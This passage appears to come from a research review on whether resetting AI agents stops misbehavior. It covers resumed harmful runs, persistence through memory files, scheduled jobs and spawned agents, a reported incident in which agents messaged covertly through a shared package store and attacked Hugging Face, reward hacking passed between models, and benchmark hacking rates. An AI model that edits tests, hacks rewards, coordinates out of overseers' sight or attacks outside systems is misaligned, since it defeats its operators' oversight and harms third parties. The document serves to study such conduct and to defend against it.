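| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
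| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Comparing resumed runs (40–95%) with legitimate tasks (0–5%) overstates the effect of the history, because the resumed context also contains the harmful request. Comparing resumed runs with the same request in a new context is fairer, and gives increases of 5 to 45 percentage points. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, nine scenarios changed from safe to harmful when the model resumed the unsafe run, and none changed from harmful to safe. For Qwen3.8-27B, two became harmful and one became safe, which is no evidence of an effect.

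The effect of a restart depends on where the harmful request came from. If the agent had picked it up during the run, for example from a web page, discarding the context would remove both the request and the plan, and the rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash would return to about 5%. If the request is part of the task, the new run receives it again, and the rate falls only to 40%.

Much of the influence seems to come from the prepared action. Wu and colleagues cut the histories at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length and had two of the models continue from each. DeepSeek V4 Flash committed a prohibited act in 85% of its runs from complete histories but in none of its 60 runs from cut ones. However, all 60 of those runs timed out or ended with the problem unresolved. GLM-5.3 Flash committed six prohibited acts in 60 runs, all from the 22 histories that ended with a complete tool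 call. The other 38 histories broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text.

This suggests that operators could remove some of the danger by deleting a pending action before the agent resumes, while keeping the rest of its context. The evidence is exploratory, because the cuts changed both the length of the history and the point at which it ended. A plan that survives in notes might have a similar effect to a pending action. In AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack, the compaction summary listed the attack among the next steps, which may have had this effect.

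RogueHandoff-20 is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in practice. One model, the Qwen version in the table's first row, wrote all the histories in response to harmful requests, and a model may respond differently to its own natural failures. Each model ran each scenario only once per condition, and a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often agents get into such a state on their own. If they do so once in 10,000 runs, even a model that always continues the misbehavior would commit few prohibited acts this way.

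### Clean retries and task success

Discarding the context could also help an agent that has simply failed. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a small model of this. An agent has to complete $T$ steps in a row, and each step fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$ in a clean context. After a failed attempt that stays in the context, the probability rises to $\varepsilon_1$. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is therefore

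$$p_0=(1-\varepsilon_0)^T\quad\text{in a clean context and}\quad p_1=(1-\varepsilon_1)^T\quad\text{after a failure},$$

with $p_1<p_0$. If the agent has $K$ attempts and keeps its context, it fails altogether only if the clean first attempt fails and so do the $K-1$ contaminated ones. If it clears the context each time, all $K$ attempts have the same chance $p_0$. The chances of at least one success are

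$$P_{\text{keep}}=1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1},\qquad P_{\text{clean}}=1-(1-p_0)^K,$$

and the difference between them is

$$P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{keep}}=(1-p_0)\left[(1-p_1)^{K-1}-(1-p_0)^{K-1}\right].$$

Because $p_1$ is smaller than $p_0$, $1-p_1$ is larger than $1-p_0$, so the difference is positive whenever there are at least two attempts and $p_0$ is below 1. The proof printed in the paper has the inequality reversed, as $p_1>p_0$. The difference would then be negative, as the proof states, but the proof still ends with the clean restart being better. That conclusion doesn't follow from the reversed inequality, but the theorem is true under the paper's original assumption.

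With $p_0=0.761$, $p_1=0.113$ and three attempts, the agent succeeds with probability $1-0.239\times0.887^2$, or 81.2%, if it keeps its context. With clean restarts, the formula gives $1-0.239^3$, or 98.6%.

The 81.2% was measured on Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the problems in a software benchmark on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang chose $p_1$ to reproduce that figure, so the close fit does not test the model. The 98.6% is a prediction for an agent that has a 76.1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, regardless of earlier failures.

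The shortfall could occur without any contamination, because real problems differ in difficulty. Yang's comparison data include two other agents that did retry from a fresh start. USEagent solved 33.2% of its problems at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, where the formula predicts 86.7%. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, where the formula predicts 79.0%. Both agents fell far short of the formula despite clean restarts, because the problems left after a failure are mostly the hard ones.

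In the beta-binomial model, Verdent's success rate would rise from 76.1% to 81.2% after three completely clean attempts if problems varied enough in difficulty to produce a correlation of about 0.81 between attempts at the same problem. That correlation is within the range that Zhou and colleagues found on their coding problems, so variation in difficulty could account for the whole gap. Measuring contamination would require retrying the same failed problems with the old context and without it.

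*Feedback That Backfires* made this kind of comparison with small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The models were more likely to repeat a failed tool call when it stayed in the context. Most of the increase (83%) came from the presence of the call itself and appeared even when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message. When the failed attempt was deleted, however, the agents repeated the exact failed call 2.6 times as often, and their success rate did not change.

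The agents repeated the mistake because the deletion restored the context that had produced it, and a model that always picks its most likely action will pick the same one again. Yang's formula assumes that every clean attempt is a new draw with a good chance of success. That assumption fails at temperature zero when the model's preferred first move is wrong, because a restart repeats that move.

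Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong worked better, removing 76% of the increase in probability and eliminating exact repeats in the test of the model's most likely next call. Operators of the coding agent could similarly start a new context with a note that the previous run failed to repair the parser, leaving out the edited tests and the reasoning that justified them. We don't yet know whether this works as well for misbehavior as for failed calls, but it is encouraging that Vaid's handover by notes removed most of the carry-over.

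## Misbehavior carried forward by files, messages and other agents

Suppose the coding agent's operators stop it after it edits the failing test, then start a new run with an empty context in the same repository. The new agent runs the tests, sees them all pass, and reports that the job is done. If the operators restart it fifty times and count test edits, the recurrence rate is zero, and they may conclude that the discarded context caused the misbehavior. If they instead run the original tests on the final code, all fifty runs count as misbehaving, although none of these agents touched a test. The first run's edit produces both results, so neither shows what a fresh agent would do about a failing test.

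### What a new run can find

Besides the edited test, the first run may have left a script that skips the test or a note describing the test as outdated in the workspace. A new agent is likely to read such files early because it has to explore the workspace to learn about the job.

Memory files can have a more direct influence. Some harnesses let an agent save notes and then add them to the first context of every later run. In the ten-task example, starting each task in a fresh context lowered the expected number of hacks from 3.8 to 1.0. Now suppose the agent records a hack in a memory file with probability $w$, and that a recorded hack raises the later rate from $a$ to $b$, just as a hack in the context did. The expected number over $N$ tasks is then

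$$Nb-(b-a)\,\frac{1-(1-aw)^N}{aw}.$$

If the agent records every hack, the number returns to 3.8 and the restarts have no benefit. If it records half of them, the number is 2.6. Real notes may have less influence, since most of the carry-over disappeared when Vaid used notes for the handover.

Once the agent has committed its edited test to a repository, everyone who copies the project afterward receives the edit, and restoring one workspace doesn't remove it from the other copies. Outside services such as databases, issue trackers and package stores can also hold material from the old run, often in places that several jobs share.

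Some leftovers from an old run can take effect without a new run finding them. A scheduled job can start an agent overnight with instructions the old run wrote. A colleague may answer a message from the old run, and the new agent may take the reply as permission. Agents that the first agent started keep their own contexts and continue working if the operators restart only the first one.

### An inventory of surviving effects

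*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) inventories these routes for a commercial coding agent in its hosted environment. In one session, the agent listed all 143 tools in its harness and used the tools' own descriptions to sort them into ten classes of effect. Six of the ten classes leave state that remains after the context is gone.

| Class of effect | Tools with this effect | Survives a context reset |
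|---|---|---|
| Change the code repository | 8 | Yes |
| Change an outside service | 40 | Yes |
| Publish to a public place | 10 | Yes |
| Send a message to a person | 11 | Yes |
| Schedule a future action | 5 | Yes |
| Start another agent | 6 | Yes |
| Write a file in the sandbox | 6 | Only within the session |
| Start a process | 4 | No |
| Reach the network | 7 | No |
| Read secrets in the environment | 1 | No |

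Some tools have several effects, and 66 of the 143 tools have at least one effect that survives. The agent could see only 43 tools when the session began and had to search for the rest, but those 43 already covered all ten classes of effect.

Removing the tools labelled as network tools would close none of the six surviving routes. Takashita concludes that operators should concentrate on what passes from one run to the next. That advice is useful, but the result only covers removing tools by label. Changing an outside service still requires a network connection, even if the harness makes it on the agent's behalf, so disconnecting the harness too would close several of the routes.

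Which classes don't survive a reset also depends on the setup. A hosted sandbox, the isolated machine on which the agent works, may disappear with the session, but an agent working on a user's own computer leaves its files there. A process can also outlive the agent that started it. Takashita says the classification comes from reading the tool descriptions, so the six classes work better as a checklist than as a measurement of what a particular reset removes.

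If each agent asks to start $b$ more agents and the harness approves each request with probability $p$, each agent starts $bp$ new agents on average. When $bp$ is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, after an expected total of $1/(1-bp)$ agents. With four requests per agent and a 20% approval rate, that is five agents, including the first. At a 30% approval rate, each agent starts 1.2 more on average, and there is about a 40% chance that the chain never dies out by itself. Takashita therefore recommends a fixed limit on the total number of activations. The calculation assumes that every agent makes the same number of requests and that approvals are independent, but the whole chain needs to be stopped even if these assumptions are wrong.

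### Supposedly separate runs

An agent can also encounter leftovers from a run unrelated to its own task. Wu and colleagues, who built the RogueHandoff-20 benchmark, examined this possibility in 14 deployment cases from 15 public repositories. The cases included coding, browser, desktop, mobile and business-software agents. The researchers read the published code and settings and ran five tests on their own machines.

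One test used mini-SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, with its default Docker setup. Docker runs each task in a container, a software environment with its own files. The researchers generated three new markers in one container and read all three, unchanged, from another container that was supposed to be separate. The transfer failed when they disabled the receiving container's network, and it also failed in Harbor, a harness that gives each session its own network by default.

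Separate containers may not be enough to isolate runs, which can also share workspaces, applications and accounts. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, two attempts at the same task had separate result files but shared a workspace, so one attempt could overwrite the other's work. Several browser benchmarks use shared applications and accounts, which could carry material from one run into a later one. Wu and colleagues inferred this from the source code and did not test it. In contrast, the retail tasks in τ-bench, another agent benchmark, load fresh data for every trial.

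The researchers selected the cases deliberately, told the receiving side where to look, and used no language models in these tests. The tests showed that data could pass between runs, but not that an agent would discover the path or act on what it found. That possibility still matters when measuring a recurrence rate. If one of fifty restarted runs leaves a shortcut where the other 49 find it, all fifty may be counted as hacks even though only one run discovered the shortcut independently.

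### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI had intended most of these agents to work in isolation, but they could all reach an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message there on May 12, during a training run, to ask other agents for a missing file. Agents later used the store as a message board. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication often began when an agent saved a note outside its context as memory and other agents noticed it.

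Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring alert led staff to the message board on June 27, but they decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents took the store offline. OpenAI replaced the store, erasing the messages, and restarted its experiments on July 7. Agents were exchanging messages through the new store within a day.

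The account of what happened next comes mainly from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents used the main new board and sent over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. About 700 of the board's users took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they hoped to find out how the evaluation would score them.

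The board let work continue after the agent that began it ran short of budget. About ten hours after one agent set up the main board, a new agent arrived with the same exercise and a much larger budget. The first agent gave it a file of findings, which the new agent used to organize the work of hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to the new agent. Some agents also left programs that sent information to the board after the agents had stopped.

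Early on July 12, many agents stopped at the same time, including the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them. The attack subsided, but other agents remained active, and OpenAI reports that agents targeted its internal network between July 13 and 19. Restarting one agent at a time would have done little, because each new instance could have read the board and resumed the work.

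During the period when the attack grew fastest, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined it. Many had found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so they were not a random group. But messages also changed what some agents did. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated because the action seemed unauthorized, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. Other agents read about the attack and refused to take part.

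Wiping the board worked much like a full reset, since the later agents had new contexts and a new store. They still created a board again, and the agent that started the main one did not know that others were already exchanging messages elsewhere in the store. Old messages therefore can't fully explain the behavior. The exercises, the starting instructions and the weights remained possible causes.

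OpenAI has some evidence for each. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the board came from that group. In a later evaluation, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's production harness and standing instructions. The weights may also have contributed, since unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that fed into the main model. OpenAI believes the behavior generalized from training in which agents were supposed to collaborate.

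The counts in this account are more reliable than the descriptions of motive. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents based on that model had taken part in the attack. They found several errors in its analysis and expect there are others. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, so the company's account is not a fully independent check either.

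### Reward hacking that spreads through shared work

Nobody ran the Hugging Face agents again without the board, so we can't tell how much their messages contributed to the incident. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested transmission under controlled conditions in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models on documents about a test environment, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for passing tests that could be passed by cheating. Two of these models served as sources. The Qwen source mostly added a file that changed how the test software reported results, and the Gemma source mostly ended the test process before it could record a failure.

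A receiving model saw three, five or ten passing programs that a source had written for other tasks, then wrote a program for a new task. A program counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one. The researchers inspected 400 programs counted as hacks, and all 400 were genuine hacks. The table gives the share of programs that were hacks for six of the 14 receiving models.

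| Receiving model | Qwen source, 3 examples | Qwen source, 10 examples | Gemma source, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The Qwen source's trick may have spread more easily because it looked like ordinary test configuration. Sources trained only on the documents or only with the reinforcement learning caused almost no hacking in the receiving models, so seeing another agent's code was not enough to cause hacking.

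A low hacking rate on the first attempt sometimes rose on later ones. When GPT-5.5 failed a task and could revise its program after seeing the test errors, it produced a hack in 15 to 25% of those cases with the Qwen source. The hacks also spread without shared code. When the Qwen source wrote plans in ordinary language for other models to implement, all 13 models tested produced some hacks, at rates of up to 41%, compared with at most 1% when the planner had not learned to hack.

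Another experiment more closely resembled restarting an agent with a memory file. The source model and the receiving model recorded their programs and test results in a shared memory, which the receiving model could read on later tasks. Hacking spread this way too, most strongly to Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7.

The source doesn't have to remain. Hu and colleagues built chains in which each agent learned from the passing programs of the one before it, with the source present only at the start. Let $x_t$ be the share of hacks among the passing programs at step $t$, and suppose each agent sees $k$ of them. When hacks are rare, the chance that an agent sees exactly one is about $kx_t$. If it then produces a hack with probability $\theta_1$, and agents that see no hack pass honestly with probability $u_0$, the next share is approximately

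$$x_{t+1}\approx \mathcal{R}x_t,\qquad \mathcal{R}=\frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

Hacking spreads if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples and $\theta_1=0.1$, agents that solve 90% of their tasks honestly give $\mathcal{R}=0.56$, and a 1% share of hacks falls to about 0.2% after three steps. If they solve only 30% honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.67 and the share grows to almost 5%. Hard tasks therefore favor the spread of hacking, because they produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks. In the experiments, hacking likewise generally faded across the full set of tasks but persisted in several chains on the hard ones.

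The sources' written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the Qwen source's hacks and nearly all of the Gemma source's. The receiving agents passed on code that contained justifications for the hacks. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, comments defending the hack became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next.

Code from the sixth agent in such a chain spread the hack more effectively than the original source's code had. With ten examples and feedback from the tests, Llama 3.3 70B's hack rate rose from 0% to 38%, and Qwen3-235B's rose from 16% to 79%. The later code may have differed in other ways, so the comments may not explain the whole increase. This is a problem for anyone restarting an agent, because the new agent can read both the hack and the argument for it in a file.

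### What a full reset has to cover

In a full reset, operators first have to stop everything that could write to the environment while they restore it. They should cancel scheduled jobs and prevent agents from starting new ones, then stop all running agents that had access to the affected state, along with any processes those agents left behind. In the opposite order, a scheduled job could start a new agent after the operators thought everything had stopped.

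Operators should next revoke the agents' credentials and hold any unsent messages. A new run should receive new credentials, because another agent may still have a copy of the old ones. Operators should then save the workspace, memory files, messages and logs where no agent can alter them. Cleaning up before making this copy can destroy evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, container resets had removed small parts of many transcripts.

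The operators should restore the files, repositories, memory stores, caches and databases only after that. All of these must go back to a point before the first contamination, which may be much earlier than the incident that revealed it. At OpenAI, more than six weeks passed between the first message and the alert that staff traced to the board. A backup of the store from early June could have restored old messages.

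Restoring an old copy also discards useful work. Takashita points out that an agent persists through the same routes it uses to do its job. Operators can keep some of the later changes by reviewing them with tests that the agent could not edit. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, separate models acting as reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that the program had passed the original test.

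Before restarting the agent, operators should check that the reset worked. They can write a unique marker wherever the old run could save data, perform the reset, and search for the marker from a new run. If the marker is still there, the reset did not clear all the saved data. Wu and colleagues recommend such tests for successive runs as well as simultaneous ones.

In the running example, the operators cancel a nightly job the coding agent scheduled and stop a second agent it started. They revoke its access to the repository and save a copy of everything. Then they restore the tests and code from before the job, and delete the memory note that calls the test outdated. The original test should now fail again, confirming that a new agent faces the same problem as the first. The operators can then count any edits the new agent itself makes to the tests.

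A reset can't undo effects outside the systems the operators control. OpenAI could replace its own package store, but Hugging Face itself had to lock the agents out of its systems. Agents had also copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and deleting the dataset would not remove copies that other people had already made. Restarting Mythos 5 would also not have undone the messages that the open-source maintainer had already read.

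If the coding agent's company has already released the program with the broken parser, restoring the repository doesn't fix the copies customers have installed. The company has to tell those customers about the fault and send them a corrected version.

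## Exploitation that comes from the weights

A full reset of the coding agent keeps only the task, the starting instructions and the weights from the run that went wrong. If training has left the model with a 60% chance of editing the tests on this job, the new run has the same 60% chance, because it draws from the same distribution.

If each run contains an exploit with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one exploit in $n$ runs is

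$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At $p=0.05$, five runs have a 23% chance of containing at least one exploit. At $p=0.6$, the chance is 99%, and on average three of the five runs contain one. If a single exploit can do lasting damage, each restart adds to the risk.

The $p$ in this formula is the rate for the job that the operators repeat, not the average over many jobs. The two agents from earlier both edit the tests in 10% of runs overall. For the agent with the same rate on every job, five runs of one job have a 41% chance of including an edit. For the agent that always edits the tests on one job in ten, the chance is 10%, but on those jobs all five runs include an edit.

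### Hacking rates across separate runs

Several benchmarks count reward hacking in fresh runs, which start the same way as a run after a full reset. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on small machine-learning projects with artificial data. Each agent writes a program that makes predictions, scores it on a public test set, and keeps improving it until time runs out.

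Each project contains a shortcut that raises the public score but fails on a hidden test set. In one type of project, many rows come from the same source, such as one device, so the agent can look up that source's past values instead of predicting new ones. In another, the public test rows have near copies in the training data. In the third, the labels are set by coin flip, so any real gain in the public score comes from fitting those particular labels.

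Two language models judged the final programs and classified 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

The definition of hacking was broad enough that a program could count as a hack because its score collapsed on the hidden set, even if the agent had meant no harm. In half of the runs, the instructions asked for the lowest error and did not forbid looking up a source's past values, which a human analyst might also have tried. But the agents often knew they were taking a shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed this awareness in every run that both judges flagged, and in 34.7% of those runs it explicitly questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway.

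Prasad and colleagues ran every combination of project type, data size and prompt ten times per agent, but generated new data each time, so no exact task was repeated. Agents hacked in some runs of the same kind of task but not in others, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a random tendency. It could also mean that some datasets reliably provoke the hack and others don't. Only repeated runs on one dataset could distinguish these explanations.

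The hacking rate clearly depended on the type of project. Agents hacked 82.5% of the projects with shared sources, 72.5% of those with near copies and 16.3% of those with random labels. Based on these averages alone, if the project type is unknown, seeing one hacked run raises the expected hacking rate for another run of the same type from 57% to 72%.

The rate for Opus 4.6 meets the numerical definition of an act that the weights drive. By the formula used for Mythos 5, an average of 76.1% means that at least 68% of the tasks have a rate above 25%, ignoring sampling error. These runs started from a fresh context, unlike the Mythos 5 scenarios. The result holds only for this class of projects, in which the agent always had instructions to pursue the lowest error and never stop.

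Thaman (2026) found much lower rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on jobs such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through logs and speeding up a program. Every job had an honest solution, but the workspace also offered shortcuts, and Thaman used fixed rules to detect their use from the logs. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model received ten generated instances of each type of job, and Thaman reports no repeated runs of the same instance.

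*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested agents on 154 hard programming problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted each problem once. Nine of the problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the specification. On those nine, the agents wrote known answers into their programs in 22 to 44% of runs, compared with 0 to 2.1% on the other 145.

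The three benchmarks therefore measure how often different models hack under different conditions, but not how often a hack recurs when the same task is rerun. Their rates are also hard to compare, because each benchmark has different shortcuts and a model's rate depends on the type of hack. Roth and colleagues report separate rates for four types.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) comes closer to measuring recurrence. In it, eight models each attempted 20 coding tasks three times. On two of the tasks, no model attempted a hack, while harder tasks tended to draw attempts from more models. This suggests that hacking clusters by task, as coding success does. However, three runs are few enough that a hack with a 20% rate would appear in none of them about half the time.

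### The effect of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate in Thaman's benchmark and DeepSeek-V3 had one of the lowest, although the two models share an architecture and the same initial training on text. After that, V3 was trained mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the jobs in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0 to 18.5%). At these rates, the chance of at least one exploit over five different jobs is 3% for V3 and 53% for R1-Zero.

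The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it appeared in all four types of job. The figures for individual types are less reliable. Thaman reports V3 rates as low as 0.4%, but ten instances with six steps each give 60 observations, so even one exploit would be a rate of 1.7%.

The comparison shows that training after the initial stage can change the exploitation rate more than twentyfold, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero also wasn't trained on the example answers, which may have taught V3 to do a job as asked. Thaman found the same pattern in other companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, while its reasoning model o3 had a rate of 11.8%. Those models also differ in ability, so this is weaker evidence.

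In August 2026, Anthropic researchers ran a more direct experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. They wanted to see what a real training run might produce if a developer made no serious effort to find and fix such flaws. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

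Hacker-Opus learned to hack its training tasks and then went on to more serious misbehavior. In simulated security exercises, it attacked outside parties' systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. The model it was trained from never made an unauthorized attack in these exercises.

Because both versions faced the same simulations, the difference must come from the weights. One simulation, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, is especially relevant to restarts. Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking the company and decided against it on ethical grounds. Hacker-Opus carried out an attack anyway, and the notes may have given it the idea.

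The comparison with the starting model does not separate the effect of the flawed environments from the effect of additional reinforcement learning of any kind. Training a copy for equally long on sound environments would help to separate them. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the recent security incidents. Anthropic's own evidence on Mythos 5 is mixed, since biased reasoning did not become more common as the model's reinforcement learning went on.

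### A stable tendency that depends on a condition

Qi and colleagues report that Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader, and also where misbehavior would not have earned a high reward. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but would comply with such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible in its surroundings.

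A tendency can therefore be fixed in the weights but appear only under certain conditions. A restart that keeps those conditions also keeps the behavior. In the example, tests grade the coding agent's work, and a full reset deliberately restores them.

An average over all jobs can hide such a tendency. Suppose an agent exploits 60% of the jobs in which it can see how its work will be scored and 1% of the others, and that one job in twenty has visible scoring. Its overall rate is

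$$0.05\times0.6+0.95\times0.01\approx 0.04.$$

Operators who use this 4% in the formula will expect at least one exploit in 18% of batches of five runs, but the true figure is 99% on a job with visible scoring.

The condition that triggers exploitation can also be a request in the prompt. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. Both found about 35% of the exploits when the prompt asked them to look. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen fell below 5%. The models were similarly able to find exploits and differed mainly in how much prompting they needed to use them.

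Harder jobs may also make exploits more common. Thaman built harder versions of each job, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but with the same shortcuts available. The median number of tool calls in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, including from 13.9% to 22.3% in R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An increase as small as Sonnet's could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in every model. A clean record on easy jobs is therefore weak evidence that a model will rarely exploit hard ones.

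Operators can test whether visible scoring triggers a behavior by running the same job from a clean start with and without signs of a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) go further and change what the model believes about its grader. They use a well-known example to explain why good results alone don't show what an agent has learned to pursue. An agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. Running right therefore earned the same reward as looking for the coin, and the agent learned to run right.

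It is debatable how far the Hacker-Opus result applies to ordinary models. Astral Codex Ten describes an argument by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist that elaborate, goal-directed misbehavior mostly stays within graded tasks, while small bad habits such as overconfidence carry over into everyday use. Nostalgebraist bases this on daily work with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, during which neither model tried to deceive the user or break into systems. One person's experience can't rule out rare acts, and OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring during ordinary engineering work. The argument may still be right that such acts are most common in graded tasks, but it offers little reassurance about coding agents, because code tests are a form of grading.

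### When a restart is enough

A restart often gives a clean run. Eight of Thaman's 13 models exploited fewer than 5% of the standard jobs. If a model exploits a job in 5% of runs and the operators restore the environment completely, the next run has a 95% chance of being clean.

But operators usually restart after an exploit, when the rate for this job is probably above average. With an average rate $\mu$ and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same job, the chance that the next run is also bad is

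$$\mu+\rho(1-\mu).$$

If the average exploitation rate is 5%, the chance that a restarted agent exploits again after an incident is 5% if jobs don't differ, 14.5% at a correlation of 0.1 and 52.5% at a correlation of 0.5. A restart is therefore likely to prevent a repeat only if both the average and the correlation are low, and the three benchmarks provide only the average.

A model can perform very consistently when it repeats a task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each and received the same partial-credit score in all five runs on 48 of them. If its misbehavior were as repeatable, a restart would rarely help.

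The best evidence that hacking can be less repeatable comes from Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's identical runs, in which even the worst pairing of harness and model was usually compliant. The runs covered only one task, and the exact interval for that pairing's violation rate is about 3% to 21%.

Restarts also help when the risk grows during a run. *Breaking Bad* (2026) measured a signal in models' internal activations that indicates how badly a task is going. In 85% of runs that ended in cheating, the signal was higher in the three turns before the cheating than it had been ten to twenty turns earlier. Given one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run would have the larger rise 77% of the time.

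The paper interprets the signal as pressure that builds up and makes cheating more likely, with no fixed threshold for when cheating begins. Starting from an empty context would remove that pressure, but it would build again on impossible tasks, which many of the paper's runs used.

### Remedies other than restarting

When a restart isn't enough, operators can change the job, the instructions or the model. The table gives measured hacking rates for some of these changes.

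| Change | Source | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests in place of faulty ones | Gabor and colleagues, three agents | 33% | 0.9% |
| A workspace with fewer shortcuts | Thaman, 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| A general rule against invalid methods | Prasad and colleagues, seven agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| A note on the validity of each experiment | Prasad and colleagues | 55.6% | 56.3% |
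| GPT-5.4 in place of Claude Opus 4.6 | Prasad and colleagues | 76.1% | 50.0% |

The largest reductions in exploitation come from changing the task itself. In *EvilGenie*, nine of 27 runs on faulty problems had answers written into the program, compared with four of 435 on sound ones. This compares different problems, though, rather than the same problems before and after repair. Gabor and colleagues also identified two of the nine faulty problems only while reviewing the runs, so hacking may have drawn attention to them. Even if all six runs on those two were hacks, the other seven problems would have three hacks in 21 runs, or 14%, still far above the 0.9% on sound problems.

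A faulty test doesn't always lead to hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters tests so that no correct program can pass them, and concludes that frontier models frequently cheat. But Gabor and colleagues report that on its version of the same collection of programming problems, GPT-5 cheated in about 0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 5%. On their own faulty problems, the rates were 44% and 33%. They suggest that a model is more willing to write in an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

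Repairs need checking too, because editing a test can break it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used *ImpossibleBench* to test models after training that rewards misbehavior, and dropped 120 of 696 altered repository tasks because the alteration had broken the test file. If nobody can repair a task in time, operators can withdraw it. Neither repairing nor withdrawing a task changes the weights, so the model keeps its tendency to exploit faulty tests and may exploit the next one.

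Thaman reduced exploits without repairing any tasks. He kept material meant for the grader out of the agent's reach, moved grading outside the workspace, checked intermediate steps and varied intermediate outputs. Together these measures lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The best single measure lowered the exploit rate only to 3.8%. Because the measures made the shortcuts harder to use, the lower rate doesn't show whether the models had become any less willing to use them.

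New instructions are the easiest change to make, but their effect varies widely between models. *BAITBENCH* tested a rule warning against methods that exploit leaked or duplicated data, which lowered the hacking rate by an average of 6.2 percentage points (interval 3.0 to 9.5). For an operator running five different projects, the chance of at least one hack would fall only from 99% to 98%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, but each of those figures has a margin of error of about ten points, so the rise may be due to chance.

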